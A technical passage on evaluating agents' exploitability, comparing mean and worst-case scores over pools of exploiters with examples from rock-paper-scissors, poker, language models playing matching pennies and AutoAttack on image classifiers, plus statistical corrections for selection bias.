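The mean is just as sensitive to duplicates of a successful exploiter. If the six additions had been near-copies of the fourth exploiter, A's mean would have risen to 68% instead of falling to 14%. The maximum would have been 95% in both cases.

Real pools contain many duplicates, because evaluators often run the same search several times from different random starting points. Many of those runs fail, and each failure lowers the mean. An evaluator who finds one exploit in ten searches has tested the agent more thoroughly than one who finds the same exploit in four searches and stops, but will report a lower mean. In the Go experiments described earlier, KataGo could beat eight old ring exploiters after nine rounds of training, but a separately trained exploiter won 81% of its games against it. If the eight had won no games, the average win rate over all nine exploiters would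 have been 9%.

A developer can also deliberately lower the average by adding weak exploiters, which take almost no effort to make. This doesn't lower the highest score, which never falls when the pool grows.

Suppose a report gives only a mean win rate m over n exploiters. Win rates can't be negative, so the highest one lies between m and the smaller of n × m and 100%. If the mean over ten exploiters is 14%, the highest win rate could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. The mean would have to be 5% or less to guarantee that none of the ten won more than half its games. If scores can be negative, the mean limits the highest score even less, because large losses by some exploiters can offset a large win by another.

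### The rock-paper-scissors benchmark

The benchmark of 43 programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors provides real examples. Lanctot and colleagues report each program's average winnings per 1,000-round episode against a program drawn at random from the pool. These winnings are the pooled average with the sign reversed, so higher is better for the program. They also report each program's within-pool exploitability, and rank the programs by average winnings minus this exploitability.

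Among the ten programs at the top of that ranking, PhasenBott has the third-highest average winnings, 232.25, and the largest within-pool exploitability, 111.71. Someone who looked only at averages would choose it over seven of the other nine, even though all seven have better worst-case results.

Even this top ten understates the problem, because the subtraction removes programs that combine a good average with a terrible worst result. Ranking all 43 programs by average winnings alone gives a different top ten:

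| Program | Average winnings | Within-pool exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| IocaineBot | 255.0 | 5.0 |
| PhasenBott | 232.2 | 111.7 |
| HalBot | 212.4 | 176.2 |
| Mod1Bot | 203.2 | 90.2 |
| BioPic | 196.4 | 36.7 |
| RobertoT | 177.8 | 50.2 |
| RussRocker4 | 172.3 | 529.8 |
| Boom | 169.1 | 27.9 |
| PredBot | 167.1 | 267.7 |

RussRocker4 and Boom have almost the same average, but RussRocker4's worst result is about nineteen times as bad. Ranking by average also penalizes safe players. A program that picks every move at random comes 27th of the 43, although no opponent can beat it on average. Inocencio ranks above it with average winnings of 17.6, but one program in the pool wins 580 points per episode from Inocencio.

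The two programs at the top do well on both measures, so a program can have a good average and a good worst case. But the average column alone doesn't show which programs have both.

#### Gains and losses that offset each other

An average can stay almost the same while the worst result changes a great deal. Lanctot and colleagues' player based on the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model won an average of 198.6 points per episode, and the 70-billion-parameter version won 201.0, but within-pool exploitability fell from 165.4 with the smaller model to 45.8 with the larger one.

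The results against individual programs explain the difference. Against Greenberg, HalBot, IocaineBot and PhasenBott, which all beat both players, the larger model lost about 435 fewer points in total. But it won 411 fewer points from Inocencio, an easily exploited program, which cancelled nearly all of the improvement. An evaluator who tracked only the average would have concluded that the extra parameters had little effect.

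Six very weak programs among the 43, including one that always plays rock and one that cycles through the three moves, supplied about two-thirds of the larger model's total winnings. Fifteen other programs beat it, most of them narrowly. Average winnings in this benchmark therefore depend mainly on how thoroughly a player beats opponents that almost any competent program can beat.

Averages over a shared pool also can't show whether its players are good or bad as a group. Whatever one program wins, another loses, so the 43 averages must add up to zero, apart from sampling error, whether the players are near-perfect or terrible. The programs' within-pool exploitabilities don't have to add up to zero.

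### Averages over opponents that the agent is meant to beat

Some researchers build agents to win as much as possible from weak opponents. They average the agent's winnings rather than exploit scores, but one opponent can distort this average in the same way.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent to recognise weak players' habits from earlier hands and exploit them. They compared its average winnings with those of simpler agents, then broke the results down by opponent, because the averages don't show whether a single opponent is responsible for the difference. The advantage was spread across opponents, though it was largest against the most exploitable players and small against cautious ones, who offer little to win.

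This check could easily have come out differently. The agent trained against seven weak players in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. One of them never bets and folds to every bet, so a best response wins 1 chip from it every hand. That is 35% of the total that best responses could win from all seven. An agent that exploited this player perfectly and broke even with the other six would average 0.14 chips per hand, while equilibrium play averages 0.08. Judged only by its average, that agent would seem good at exploiting weak players in general, even though it exploits only one.

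The unit also affects what an average can show. Against a second group of Kuhn opponents, which the agent had not met in training, its average winnings in chips hardly seemed to improve. Murgoci and colleagues then divided the winnings from each opponent by what a best response would win, and the average of these shares rose steadily. An average in chips gives more influence to opponents who have more to lose, and the best-response winnings in this group range from 0.001 to 0.439 chips per hand. Dividing gives each opponent equal influence but fails when an opponent is almost perfect. Murgoci and colleagues had to leave out the opponent with only 0.001 chips to win, because random error would have swamped its share.

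The agent in *StratFormer*, which also adapts to weak opponents, won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did against twelve opponents in Leduc poker. Most of this comes from a gain of 0.821 against one wildly aggressive player, and the average gain over the other eleven is 0.041. The agent did worse than equilibrium play against four of the twelve. The largest shortfall was 0.171, against a player who calls somewhat too often. That player won 0.165 big blinds per hand from the agent, although nobody had designed it to do so.

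The mismatch can be even starker when exact exploitability is available. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* compares several ways of exploiting 24 scripted opponents in Leduc poker. Gains are in chips per hand above the game value, and the last column gives the exploitability of the worst strategy each method played.

| Method | Average gain over 24 opponents | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
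| Play only strategies whose exploitability is at most 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Toss a coin between equilibrium play and a best response to the estimated opponent | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Play an exact best response to each opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The first two methods have nearly the same average, but the coin-tossing method can lose more than thirteen times as much to an opponent who knows its strategy. Testing against more scripted opponents of the same kind would probably not have exposed this, because they have habits the agent can exploit and don't try to exploit the agent themselves.

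### Where averaging is correct

Exploitability itself contains averages. In general, it averages over whatever chance or the agent decides and takes the maximum over whatever the opponent decides.

Averaging over repeated games follows this rule, because neither side controls the cards. An exploiter that wins a large pot once in ten hands and loses a little in the other nine deserves a score based on all ten. The evaluator needs many games for each exploiter precisely to average out such luck. (Positions or prompts are a harder case, because an opponent can sometimes choose them.)

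#### The agent's own mixture

Some agents choose at random among several policies before each game. If the agent chooses policy πᵢ with probability wᵢ, and the opponent can't see the choice, the exploitability of the whole mixture is:

max over π₂ of [ sum over i of wᵢ × u₂(πᵢ, π₂) ] − v₂

Exploitability is the highest average payoff that any single exploiter can get against the agent's mix of policies. An evaluator who finds the best exploiter for each policy separately and then averages the results will usually overstate it. For example, an agent that chooses between always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors with equal probability has three policies with an exploitability of 1 each, so their average is 1. But the mixture is the uniform player, whose exploitability is 0 because no single opponent can counter all three policies at once.

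The mixture's exploitability is therefore at most the average of the separate exploitabilities. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* applies this limit to its method of tossing a coin to choose between an equilibrium strategy and a best response. The equilibrium strategy has essentially zero exploitability, so the mixture can be at most half as exploitable as the best response. Since the mixture's exploitability reached 2.04, the best response's must have been at least about 4.08.

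Cloud and colleagues use a correct average of this kind in their study of *fictitious play*, a method that repeatedly computes a best response to the average of the opponent's earlier strategies. The average strategy approaches an equilibrium, so the method outputs a mixture of all the strategies it has played. Their variant, anticipatory fictitious play, first computes how an opponent would exploit the current average, then adds a strategy that also accounts for that attack.

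In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, each run produced a sequence of eleven policies. They estimated the exploitability of the mixture of the first t policies as the average winnings of policy t + 1 against them. This is a proper exploit score for the mixture because there is only one exploiter and the average is over the agent's random choice of policy. In a simple fighting game with a maximum score of 20, the final estimates were 10.6 for ordinary fictitious play and 7.4 for the new variant.

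The quality of the estimate depends on that one exploiter. Cloud and colleagues warn that the estimate could be low because the policies had learned nothing, leaving the exploiter too weak to find any faults. As a check, they played the two methods' policies against each other and found no significant difference in strength in the fighting game. This makes it less likely that one method produced worse exploiters.

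The comparison may still favour the new variant. According to the paper, each policy in ordinary fictitious play trained against all the earlier ones, while each policy in the new variant trained against only about half of them. The estimates for both average over all the earlier policies, so the new variant's exploiter may have been less well prepared for the mixture it had to beat. That would make the variant look harder to exploit than it is.

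#### Opponents as the agent will meet them

An average over opponents is appropriate when they don't choose their strategies in response to the agent and the weights match how often the agent will face each one, as in a tournament with a known field of entrants. For example, average winnings in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark are the right measure for someone who wants to do well in another tournament with the same 43 programs.

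Whether agent A or agent B is better depends on the weights. If a fraction q of opponents use the fourth exploiter and the rest use the others, opponents will win an average of 5% + 90% × q of their games against A and 35% against B. A is the better choice as long as fewer than a third of opponents use the fourth exploiter. If only one opponent in a hundred does, A will lose about 6% of its games, and choosing B as a precaution would mean losing about six times as many.

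Taking an equal-weight average over a pool implicitly sets q, the fraction of opponents who will use the successful exploiter, to a quarter if the pool has four exploiters and a tenth if it has ten. These fractions depend only on how many exploiters the evaluator collected, which has nothing to do with who will play against the agent.

Even a carefully measured q may become inaccurate. Once an exploiter that works becomes known, as the ring attack on KataGo did, opponents who can choose freely have good reason to switch to it. The average is a reasonable forecast for opponents who don't know about the weakness or don't care about winning, but it gets steadily worse as opponents learn of the weakness.

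### The case for reporting the mean as well

One advantage of the mean is that it is less noisy than a single exploiter's result. Suppose ten exploiters each play 100 games and each has a true win rate of 35%. The typical sampling error is about 4.8 percentage points for one exploiter and about 1.5 points for the mean of all ten. This makes the mean useful for noticing small changes between versions of an agent.

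The maximum also tends to be too high, because the largest of several noisy results is often one that noise has inflated. Lanctot and colleagues tested a player who chooses every move at random, whose true score is zero against any opponent. Its average over the pool was 0.00, but its within-pool exploitability was 9.31. They attribute the excess partly to taking the maximum of noisy estimates. An error of 9 points is harmless next to a weakness of several hundred, but it matters when comparing players who are both hard to exploit.

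The mean also helps show how widespread a weakness is. Suppose a third agent, C, loses 95% of its games to each of the four exploiters. A and C have the same highest score, but their means are 27.5% and 95%. A's developer can concentrate on one exploit, and opponents who don't know about it will usually lose. C usually loses to every kind of opponent the evaluator tried, so it probably needs a more thorough repair. This assumes that the exploiters differ from one another, since four copies of one exploit would also give a mean of 95%.

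Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither average winnings nor resistance to a determined opponent is enough on its own, and the results for the three agents support this. The mean is how much an opponent picked at random from the pool would win on average, whereas an opponent who has seen the results and can choose which exploiter to use would win the maximum.

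## Weaknesses that appear only in some situations

An agent may defend well in one seat but badly in another, or answer one prompt unpredictably and another the same way every time. Evaluators usually test an agent in many situations (seats, starting positions, prompts, pictures to classify) and average the results. If they use several exploiters, they also take the highest score, and the result depends on whether they do this before or after averaging.

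Suppose exploiters are scored by win rate and two situations are equally likely. Each of two exploiters always wins in one situation and never in the other.

| Exploiter | First situation | Second situation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Second | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Highest | 100% | 100% | |

Taking the highest score in each situation and then averaging gives 100%. Averaging each exploiter's scores and then taking the highest gives 50%, and so does averaging all four scores.

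In general, let aⱼ(s) be the score of exploiter j in situation s, p(s) the probability of that situation, and n the number of exploiters. The three figures are:

mean of the worst scores = sum over s of p(s) × [ max over j of aⱼ(s) ]

worst exploiter's mean = max over j of [ sum over s of p(s) × aⱼ(s) ]

overall mean = (1/n) × sum over j of [ sum over s of p(s) × aⱼ(s) ]

("Worst" means worst for the agent, so the highest exploit score.) The average of the highest scores across situations is always at least the highest mean of any exploiter, which is at least the average of all the exploiters' means. The first inequality holds because the highest score in each situation is at least the score of the exploiter with the highest mean, so the average of the highest scores is at least that exploiter's mean. The second holds because the largest of n means can't be smaller than their average.

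The first two figures are equal only if a single exploiter gets the highest score in every situation that can occur. Otherwise, the evaluator has to decide which figure applies.

### What the exploiter can see

If an exploiter can see which situation it is in, it can play like the first exploiter in one and like the second in the other. This strategy is legal and wins every game in the example. The mean of the worst scores is then the score of an opponent that could be built, so it is a valid lower bound on exploitability.

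If the exploiter can't tell the two situations apart, they belong to one information set, and it must play the same way in both. The combined strategy then breaks the rules, and 100% may be far more than any legal opponent could win. The valid figure from the pool is the mean for the most damaging single exploiter, 50%. Reporting 100% would be the same mistake as letting a Kuhn poker opponent act on the agent's hidden card.

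An exploiter may also be unable to tell some situations apart. The evaluator should then group the situations that look the same to the exploiter, average each exploiter's scores within each group, take the highest average in each group, and average over the groups. The exact best-response calculation treats information sets the same way.

Players know which seat they are in, so the right figure for seats is the average of the results from a separate exploiter for each seat. Dewey and colleagues used this average for their Liar's Poker agent, Solly. A single exploiter that had to play the same way in every seat could not have done better.

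Sometimes the opponent can also choose the situation. Suppose an agent always loses from one of a hundred starting positions and never loses from the others. The mean of the worst scores across positions is 1%, but an opponent who can pick the losing position, or steer the game into it, wins every time. The relevant figure is then the highest score that any exploiter achieves in any situation.

### Language models playing matching pennies

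A language model can look unpredictable on average while being completely predictable to anyone who knows its prompt. In the preprint *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026), Foster tested six models on a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. The table gives the prizes as multiples of a base prize, with Row's prize first.

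| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. These are equal when p is one half, so in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time, whatever k is. By a similar calculation, Column plays Left with probability 1/k. On average, Column then earns 1.5 and Row earns 2 − 1/k.

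Foster wrote twelve versions of the prompt for each combination of role, multiplier and base prize. The versions used three pairs of letters as names for the actions, with each pair assigned both ways round and the actions listed in both orders. The models answered each prompt many times, always in a new conversation. The prizes were hypothetical, and nobody played the other role.

At k = 2, all six models chose Top in about half of their replies as Row when they reasoned before answering. They almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and half of the prompts listed Top first, so the even split only resembled equilibrium play. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Two other open-weight models, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, chose it in 1,432 and 1,438 replies, and the three commercial models chose it in 348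 to 355 of 360.

The pooled share would be about one half for any model. When k = 2, swapping the names of both players' actions leaves the game unchanged, so the twelve versions are six prompts, each counted twice, once with a given letter as Top and once with it as Bottom.

The result is much like the example with two exploiters. A column player who doesn't know the listing order earns 1.5 on average from Gemma 4 at k = 2, whichever action it picks. A player who knows the order can mismatch every time and earn 2, a third more. The prizes always add up to 3 at this multiplier, so the extra 0.5 comes out of Gemma 4's earnings.

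At higher multipliers, the models also had a weakness that an opponent could exploit without knowing the listing order. Row's large prize drew them to Top, which they chose in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8. Human players in an earlier experiment with this game chose Top 96% of the time. Foster read 16 of Gemma 4's replies at k = 4 and k = 8, and in all of them the model worked out the equilibrium correctly but then argued for one particular action.

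#### An opponent fitted to each prompt

To measure how much an opponent could win, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to pick the opponent's better action, then scored that action on the other half. (The next section explains why the halves must be separate.) Gains are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes and prompts, with 95% confidence intervals. The first column shows the gain for an opponent who knows the model's role and the multiplier but not which version of the prompt the model received. It is calculated from each model's pooled choices, which Foster also lists.

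| Model | Prompt unknown, no randomiser | Fitted to each prompt, no randomiser | Fitted to each prompt, with randomiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 38 | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
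| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

Without a randomiser, knowing the prompt nearly doubles the gain against Gemma 4 and Haiku but adds little against Luna. An opponent can get this extra gain if a company deploys a model with a prompt that outsiders can see or guess. The opponent can then run the same prompt on its own copy of the model and count the answers. If the prompt is secret and varies, the first column is closer to the real risk.

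The randomiser was an optional tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. It helped all six models, but Gemma 4 used it in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 and only 7% at the higher multipliers, where it kept choosing Top almost every time as Row. Haiku used it in 99% of its decisions overall.

In a separate task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use. Without the tool, they nearly always chose the more likely action when the probabilities were unequal. With it, their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. So they could follow a given mixture with the tool, and their remaining weaknesses in the game came mostly from choosing the wrong mixture or not mixing at all.

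The results for Haiku and Luna with the randomiser don't show that either model is safe. Foster collected only ten replies per prompt from the commercial models, which left five for choosing the opponent's action. An opponent who knew the exact probabilities might gain up to 14.3% against Haiku and 18.5% against Luna, according to Foster's upper bounds. The lower bounds for Gemma 4 and Nemotron are 6.3% and 8.7%, so both were still exploitable.

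With small samples, an opponent fitted to each prompt can gain less than one that doesn't know the prompt. With the randomiser, the pooled choices imply that an opponent who didn't know the prompt would gain about 5.5% against Qwen3.8, while the opponent fitted to each prompt gained 3.9%. This would be impossible with true payoffs, but the fitted opponent had only 20 replies per prompt to learn from, so it sometimes picked the worse action. When there is little data for each situation, an evaluator should also try opponents that ignore the differences between situations.

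#### One bad condition out of six

The gains in the table are averages over two roles and three multipliers, which can hide a large gain in one of the six conditions. Most of the 13.7% gain against Nemotron comes from when it played Column at k = 8, where it chose Left 30.6% of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5%. A row player who always chose Top there would earn 3.14 times the base prize, 68% more than in equilibrium, so an opponent who could choose which version of the game to play would choose this one.

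Nemotron can gain too, because the game isn't zero-sum at k = 8. Against a row player who always chose Top, it would earn 1.69, more than its equilibrium payoff of 1.5. Foster's gains measure how much an opponent can profit from a model's habits, and this is always the same as the model's loss only at k = 2.

An evaluator also has to split the results by the right feature. When Nemotron answered without reasoning and the actions were called W and Z, it chose Z about 74% of the time. An evaluator who compared only the two listing orders would have missed this preference, because Nemotron chose the first-listed action 49.9% of the time.

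A weakness can also depend on what happened in the previous round. Foster asked the models to choose between two actions with equal probability ten times in a row, showing them their earlier choices. Five of the six chose each action about half the time but switched after 80% to 99% of their choices, so an opponent who had seen the last choice could usually have predicted the next.

### Image classifiers and AutoAttack

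Researchers who test image classifiers usually take the worst case in each situation before averaging. An attacker changes a picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to try to make the classifier mislabel it. Each picture is a situation and each attack method is an exploiter. The standard measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every attack tried.

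The usual threat model lets the attacker see the picture and the classifier, try several attacks, and keep whichever works. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) applies this model in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, which follows the classifier's gradients (which show how each pixel affects the output) towards a wrong label. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients.

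The table shows the results for one defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The defence's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

| Attack | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% | 20.72% |
| APGD, first version | 39.99% | 60.01% |
| APGD, second version | 32.34% | 67.66% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 20.72% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% | 79.56% |
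| Mean of the four attacks | 43.01% | 56.99% |
| Worst attack on each picture | 18.50% | 81.50% |

The last column follows the proved order: 81.50% for the most effective attack on each picture, 79.56% for the most effective single attack, and 56.99% for the overall mean. FAB broke nothing here, so an evaluator who ran only FAB would have found no weakness.

The first two figures differ by only about 2 points, and the difference was hardly ever larger for the other classifiers in Croce and Hein's main comparison. This is probably because each attack already searches for a different change to every picture, so even a single attack adapts to the situation. Including at least one suitable attack mattered far more. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 classifiers without random components, by more than 10 points in 13 cases.

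Taking the worst case for each picture is also safer here than in most games. If the classifier isn't random, one altered picture with the wrong label proves that the attack works, and no luck is involved. (The choice of test pictures can still affect the total.)

#### AutoAttack in 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Researchers still use weaker tests too, and the choice of test can change a ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results under both a single attack and AutoAttack for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under the single attack, one classifier scored 48.4% and another 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the first scored 42.4% and the second 43.1%,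 which reversed their order.

Even AutoAttack users sometimes shorten it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the FAB attack, cut the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tested a quarter of the images. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, a small error that can still exceed the gap between leaderboard entries.

AutoAttack's main limitation, which any finite pool shares, is that it provides no way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They built larger sets of attacks that look for the smallest change to each picture that fools the classifier, and kept the smallest change that any attack found. More computation can lower the resulting estimate of robustness but not raise it. They chose the sets using 17 classifiers and tested them on 13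 others.

How much the new sets improved on AutoAttack depended on how changes to a picture were measured. With a limit on the total change (its Euclidean length), the largest set was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers, and robust accuracy measured with it was 1.5 points lower on average. With a separate limit on the change to each pixel, which is the most common test, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger six years after its release, by 0.2 points on average.

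Scionis and colleagues also varied the size of the change that an attacker may make, which most leaderboards fix at one value. With limits on the total change, 17 of 20 classifiers on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the ranking as the size varied. A ranking at one size may therefore be a poor guide for someone who expects larger or smaller changes. Their own estimates also depend on their pool of attacks, which all use gradients and so may fail against a defence that hides its gradients without making the classifier more robust.

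RobustBench's rankings show how a fixed set of attacks can place a defence too high. MeanSparse, a component that developers can add to a trained classifier, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, ahead of the top entry's 73.71%. Modified versions of two of AutoAttack's attacks then lowered its score to 73.10%, below the top entry. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the top entry's 42.66%. Defences for language models have the same problem, because a good result against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

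## Sampling error when the worst result is selected

The result of a game often depends on luck, unlike a test of whether an altered picture fools a classifier. If an evaluator plays a limited number of games with each exploiter and reports the highest score, that score will therefore tend to be too high. Statisticians call this error *selection bias*.

Suppose four exploiters each have a true win rate of 35% against an agent, and the evaluator runs 100 games for each. The *standard error* of each measured win rate, which is its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 100), or 4.8 percentage points. One exploiter might win 31% of its games and another 40%, and the evaluator would report the 40%.

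With K equally good exploiters, each measured separately with standard error s:

expected highest score ≈ true score + s × m(K)

Here m(K) is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

| Exploiters, each with a true win rate of 35% | m(K) | Expected highest, 100 games each | Expected highest, 1,000 games each |
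|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 39.9% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 42.3% | 37.3% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 45.7% | 38.4% |

The bias grows slowly as the pool grows, and ten times as many games cut it by about two-thirds.

Selection bias is largest when the exploiters are equally good. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that, on average, the highest of several unbiased estimates is never too low, and is exactly right only if the truly best options always have the highest estimate. Agent A from earlier, which loses 95% of its games against one exploiter and 5% against each of the others, nearly meets this condition. Selection bias therefore barely affects estimates of glaring weaknesses, but it matters more for strong agents, whose exploiters all have similar scores.

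The formula assumes that measured scores roughly follow a bell curve. Van Hasselt quotes a bound that holds for any distribution, under which the bias is at most s × √(K − 1). For fifty exploiters, that is 7s instead of 2.25s. The bias in ordinary win rates is far below that limit. But in no-limit poker, where a few huge pots can decide a match, an evaluator needs many more hands before trusting the formula.

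### Random play in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark

Random play can be used to check for error in the benchmark of 43 programs, because its true exploitability is zero. Lanctot and colleagues report its within-pool exploitability as 9.31 in one table and 1.2 in another, so both values are entirely error.

Against random play, each round is equally likely to be a win, a tie or a loss, so the variance of its score is 2/3. The total score over a 1,000-round episode has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 2/3), or 25.8 points. For 43 programs, m(K) is about 2.19.

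| Table | Episodes per program | Standard error | Predicted highest score | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the 43 programs | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Comparison with learning agents | 50 (assumed) | 3.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

The prediction uses 50 episodes because Lanctot and colleagues averaged each program's results over the 50 most recent evaluations. It assumes that each evaluation was one episode and that they took the highest score within each of their five runs before averaging the runs. Under those assumptions, sampling noise accounts for most of both figures.

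Lanctot and colleagues blame deterministic random number generators as well as the maximum over noisy estimates. A computer's "random" moves come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If several episodes reuse a seed, a program that happens to do well against that sequence will do well each time, so running more episodes won't average out its luck. Lanctot and colleagues don't separate the two effects, but the predictions come close without accounting for reused seeds.

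The estimates from the learned exploiters had the same problem, since each was the best of eight results. The lowest estimate for any of the 43 programs was 4.8, so the estimate for random play was at least 4.8, and all of it was error.

Random play also gives a baseline for reading other low scores. Tested in the same way, a Q-learner that remembers ten rounds scored 8.62 and a network trained with A2C scored 9.84. The Q-learner can't really be less exploitable than random play, and noise could explain the difference between either agent's score and random play's.

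The scores for the language-model players come from even less data, since each is an average over ten runs. If each run was one episode and results vary about as much as they do against random play, the standard error is about 8 points. PhasenBott won 45.8 points per episode from the largest model and Greenberg won 39.8, so the evaluator can't be confident which is the better exploiter. An error of this size matters little for the improvement from 323.0 to 45.8, but distinguishing 45.8 from 40 would take more episodes.

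### Fresh games for the selected exploiter

The simplest remedy is to choose the exploiter with the highest score, discard that score, and play new games. If the new games give results x₁ to x_M, the estimate is:

score of the selected exploiter ≈ (x₁ + … + x_M) / M

If the agent plays new games against the selected exploiter, the exploiter's average score in those games is an unbiased estimate of its true score, because the luck that helped it get selected has no effect on them. The average is also an unbiased estimate of a lower bound on exploitability, even if another exploiter in the pool is stronger.

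If playing new games is impractical, the evaluator can split the existing ones, choosing the exploiter with one half and scoring it with the other, as Foster did with language models' replies. The table compares the approaches for four exploiters, using the bell-curve approximation. In the first two columns, the evaluator has 100 games per exploiter. In the last column, the evaluator uses those 100 games to choose an exploiter and then plays new ones.

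| True win rates | Report the highest | Choose on 50 games, score on the other 50 | Choose on 100 games, then play fresh ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four 35% | 39.9% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| One 45%, three 35% | 45.5% | 41.9% | 43.4% |

In the second row, the true maximum is 45%, and splitting the games gives a larger error than reporting the highest score. With only 50 games each, the evaluator picks the best exploiter about 69% of the time and otherwise scores a worse one, which lowers the estimate on average. Van Hasselt proves that split estimates are never too high on average. No method is unbiased for every possible set of true scores, even if the results are normally distributed.

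Splitting or replaying is still better for showing that a weakness exists, because its expected result can't exceed the agent's true exploitability. When one exploiter is clearly ahead, the plain maximum may give a closer estimate of the highest score in the pool.

*Cross-validation* repeats the split with different parts of the data and averages the results, so every game contributes to the scoring. With ten parts, the usual version chooses the opponent using nine and scores it on the tenth. Using more games to choose makes a wrong choice less likely, but it leaves fewer games for each score, which makes the score noisier.

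### A margin that covers the whole pool

An evaluator can also keep all the games and subtract a margin large enough to allow for the selection. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of N independent games exceeds its true value by t or more to e^(−2Nt²). With K exploiters, the chance that at least one average is that far too high is at most K times as large. Setting K × e^(−2Nt²) equal to a chosen error probability δ and solving for t gives:

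lower bound = highest measured score − √( ln(K/δ) / (2N) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true within-pool exploitability is at least this bound, and therefore the agent's true exploitability is too. If scores have a different range, the evaluator multiplies the margin by that range, and if the game value isn't zero, the evaluator subtracts it.

If the best of fifty exploiters wins 46 of 100 games, the margin at δ = 0.05 is 19 points and the lower bound is 27%. Replaying that exploiter for 1,000 fresh games reduces the margin to 3.9 points, because the sample is larger and K drops out of the formula. If its true win rate is 35%, the new lower bound will be around 31%.

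Replaying also takes far fewer games. A margin of 5 points that holds for all fifty exploiters at once takes about 1,380 games each, or 69,000 in total. Playing 100 games with each exploiter to choose one, then 600 more to score it, gives the same margin for that exploiter with 5,600 games in total.

Hoeffding's margin depends on the range of possible scores, so it can be far too cautious. Episodes in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark can score anything from −1,000 to 1,000, so with 1,000 episodes per program the margin is 116 points. An evaluator can instead estimate the standard error from the measured variation and assume that average scores follow a normal distribution. Covering 43 programs at δ = 0.05 then requires a margin of 3.05 standard errors, or about 2.5 points against random play. The score of 1.2 for random play is well within that margin.

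Large weaknesses are still clear after such corrections. In the no-limit poker tests described earlier, Lisý and Bowling won 3,302 ± 122 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Act1, the highest result among the three settings in that table. Widening the margin to cover all three settings reduces the lower bound from 3,180 to about 3,150.

### Spending games on the promising exploiters

Giving every exploiter the same number of games wastes most of them on exploiters with no chance of coming first. An evaluator with fifty exploiters and 3,000 games could instead play 20 games with each, 100 more with the best ten, and 500 more with the best two. The last two would have 620 games each instead of 60, and their standard error would fall from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

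The early rounds can eliminate a good exploiter by bad luck. After 20 games, the standard error of a win rate is about 11 percentage points, which is enough to hide a 10-point advantage, although an exploiter with a true win rate of 95% would almost certainly survive among others that win 5%. Waiting for proof before dropping any exploiter takes many games. Lanier and colleagues saw this problem when they compared ways of solving games between pools of attackers and defenders. One method stopped sampling a payoff only when its confidence interval showed that it couldn't affect the answer. Even with a hundred times as much simulation as it normally takes to evaluate every pairing, the method stopped sampling only 0.5% of the payoffs in one game and 6.1% in another.

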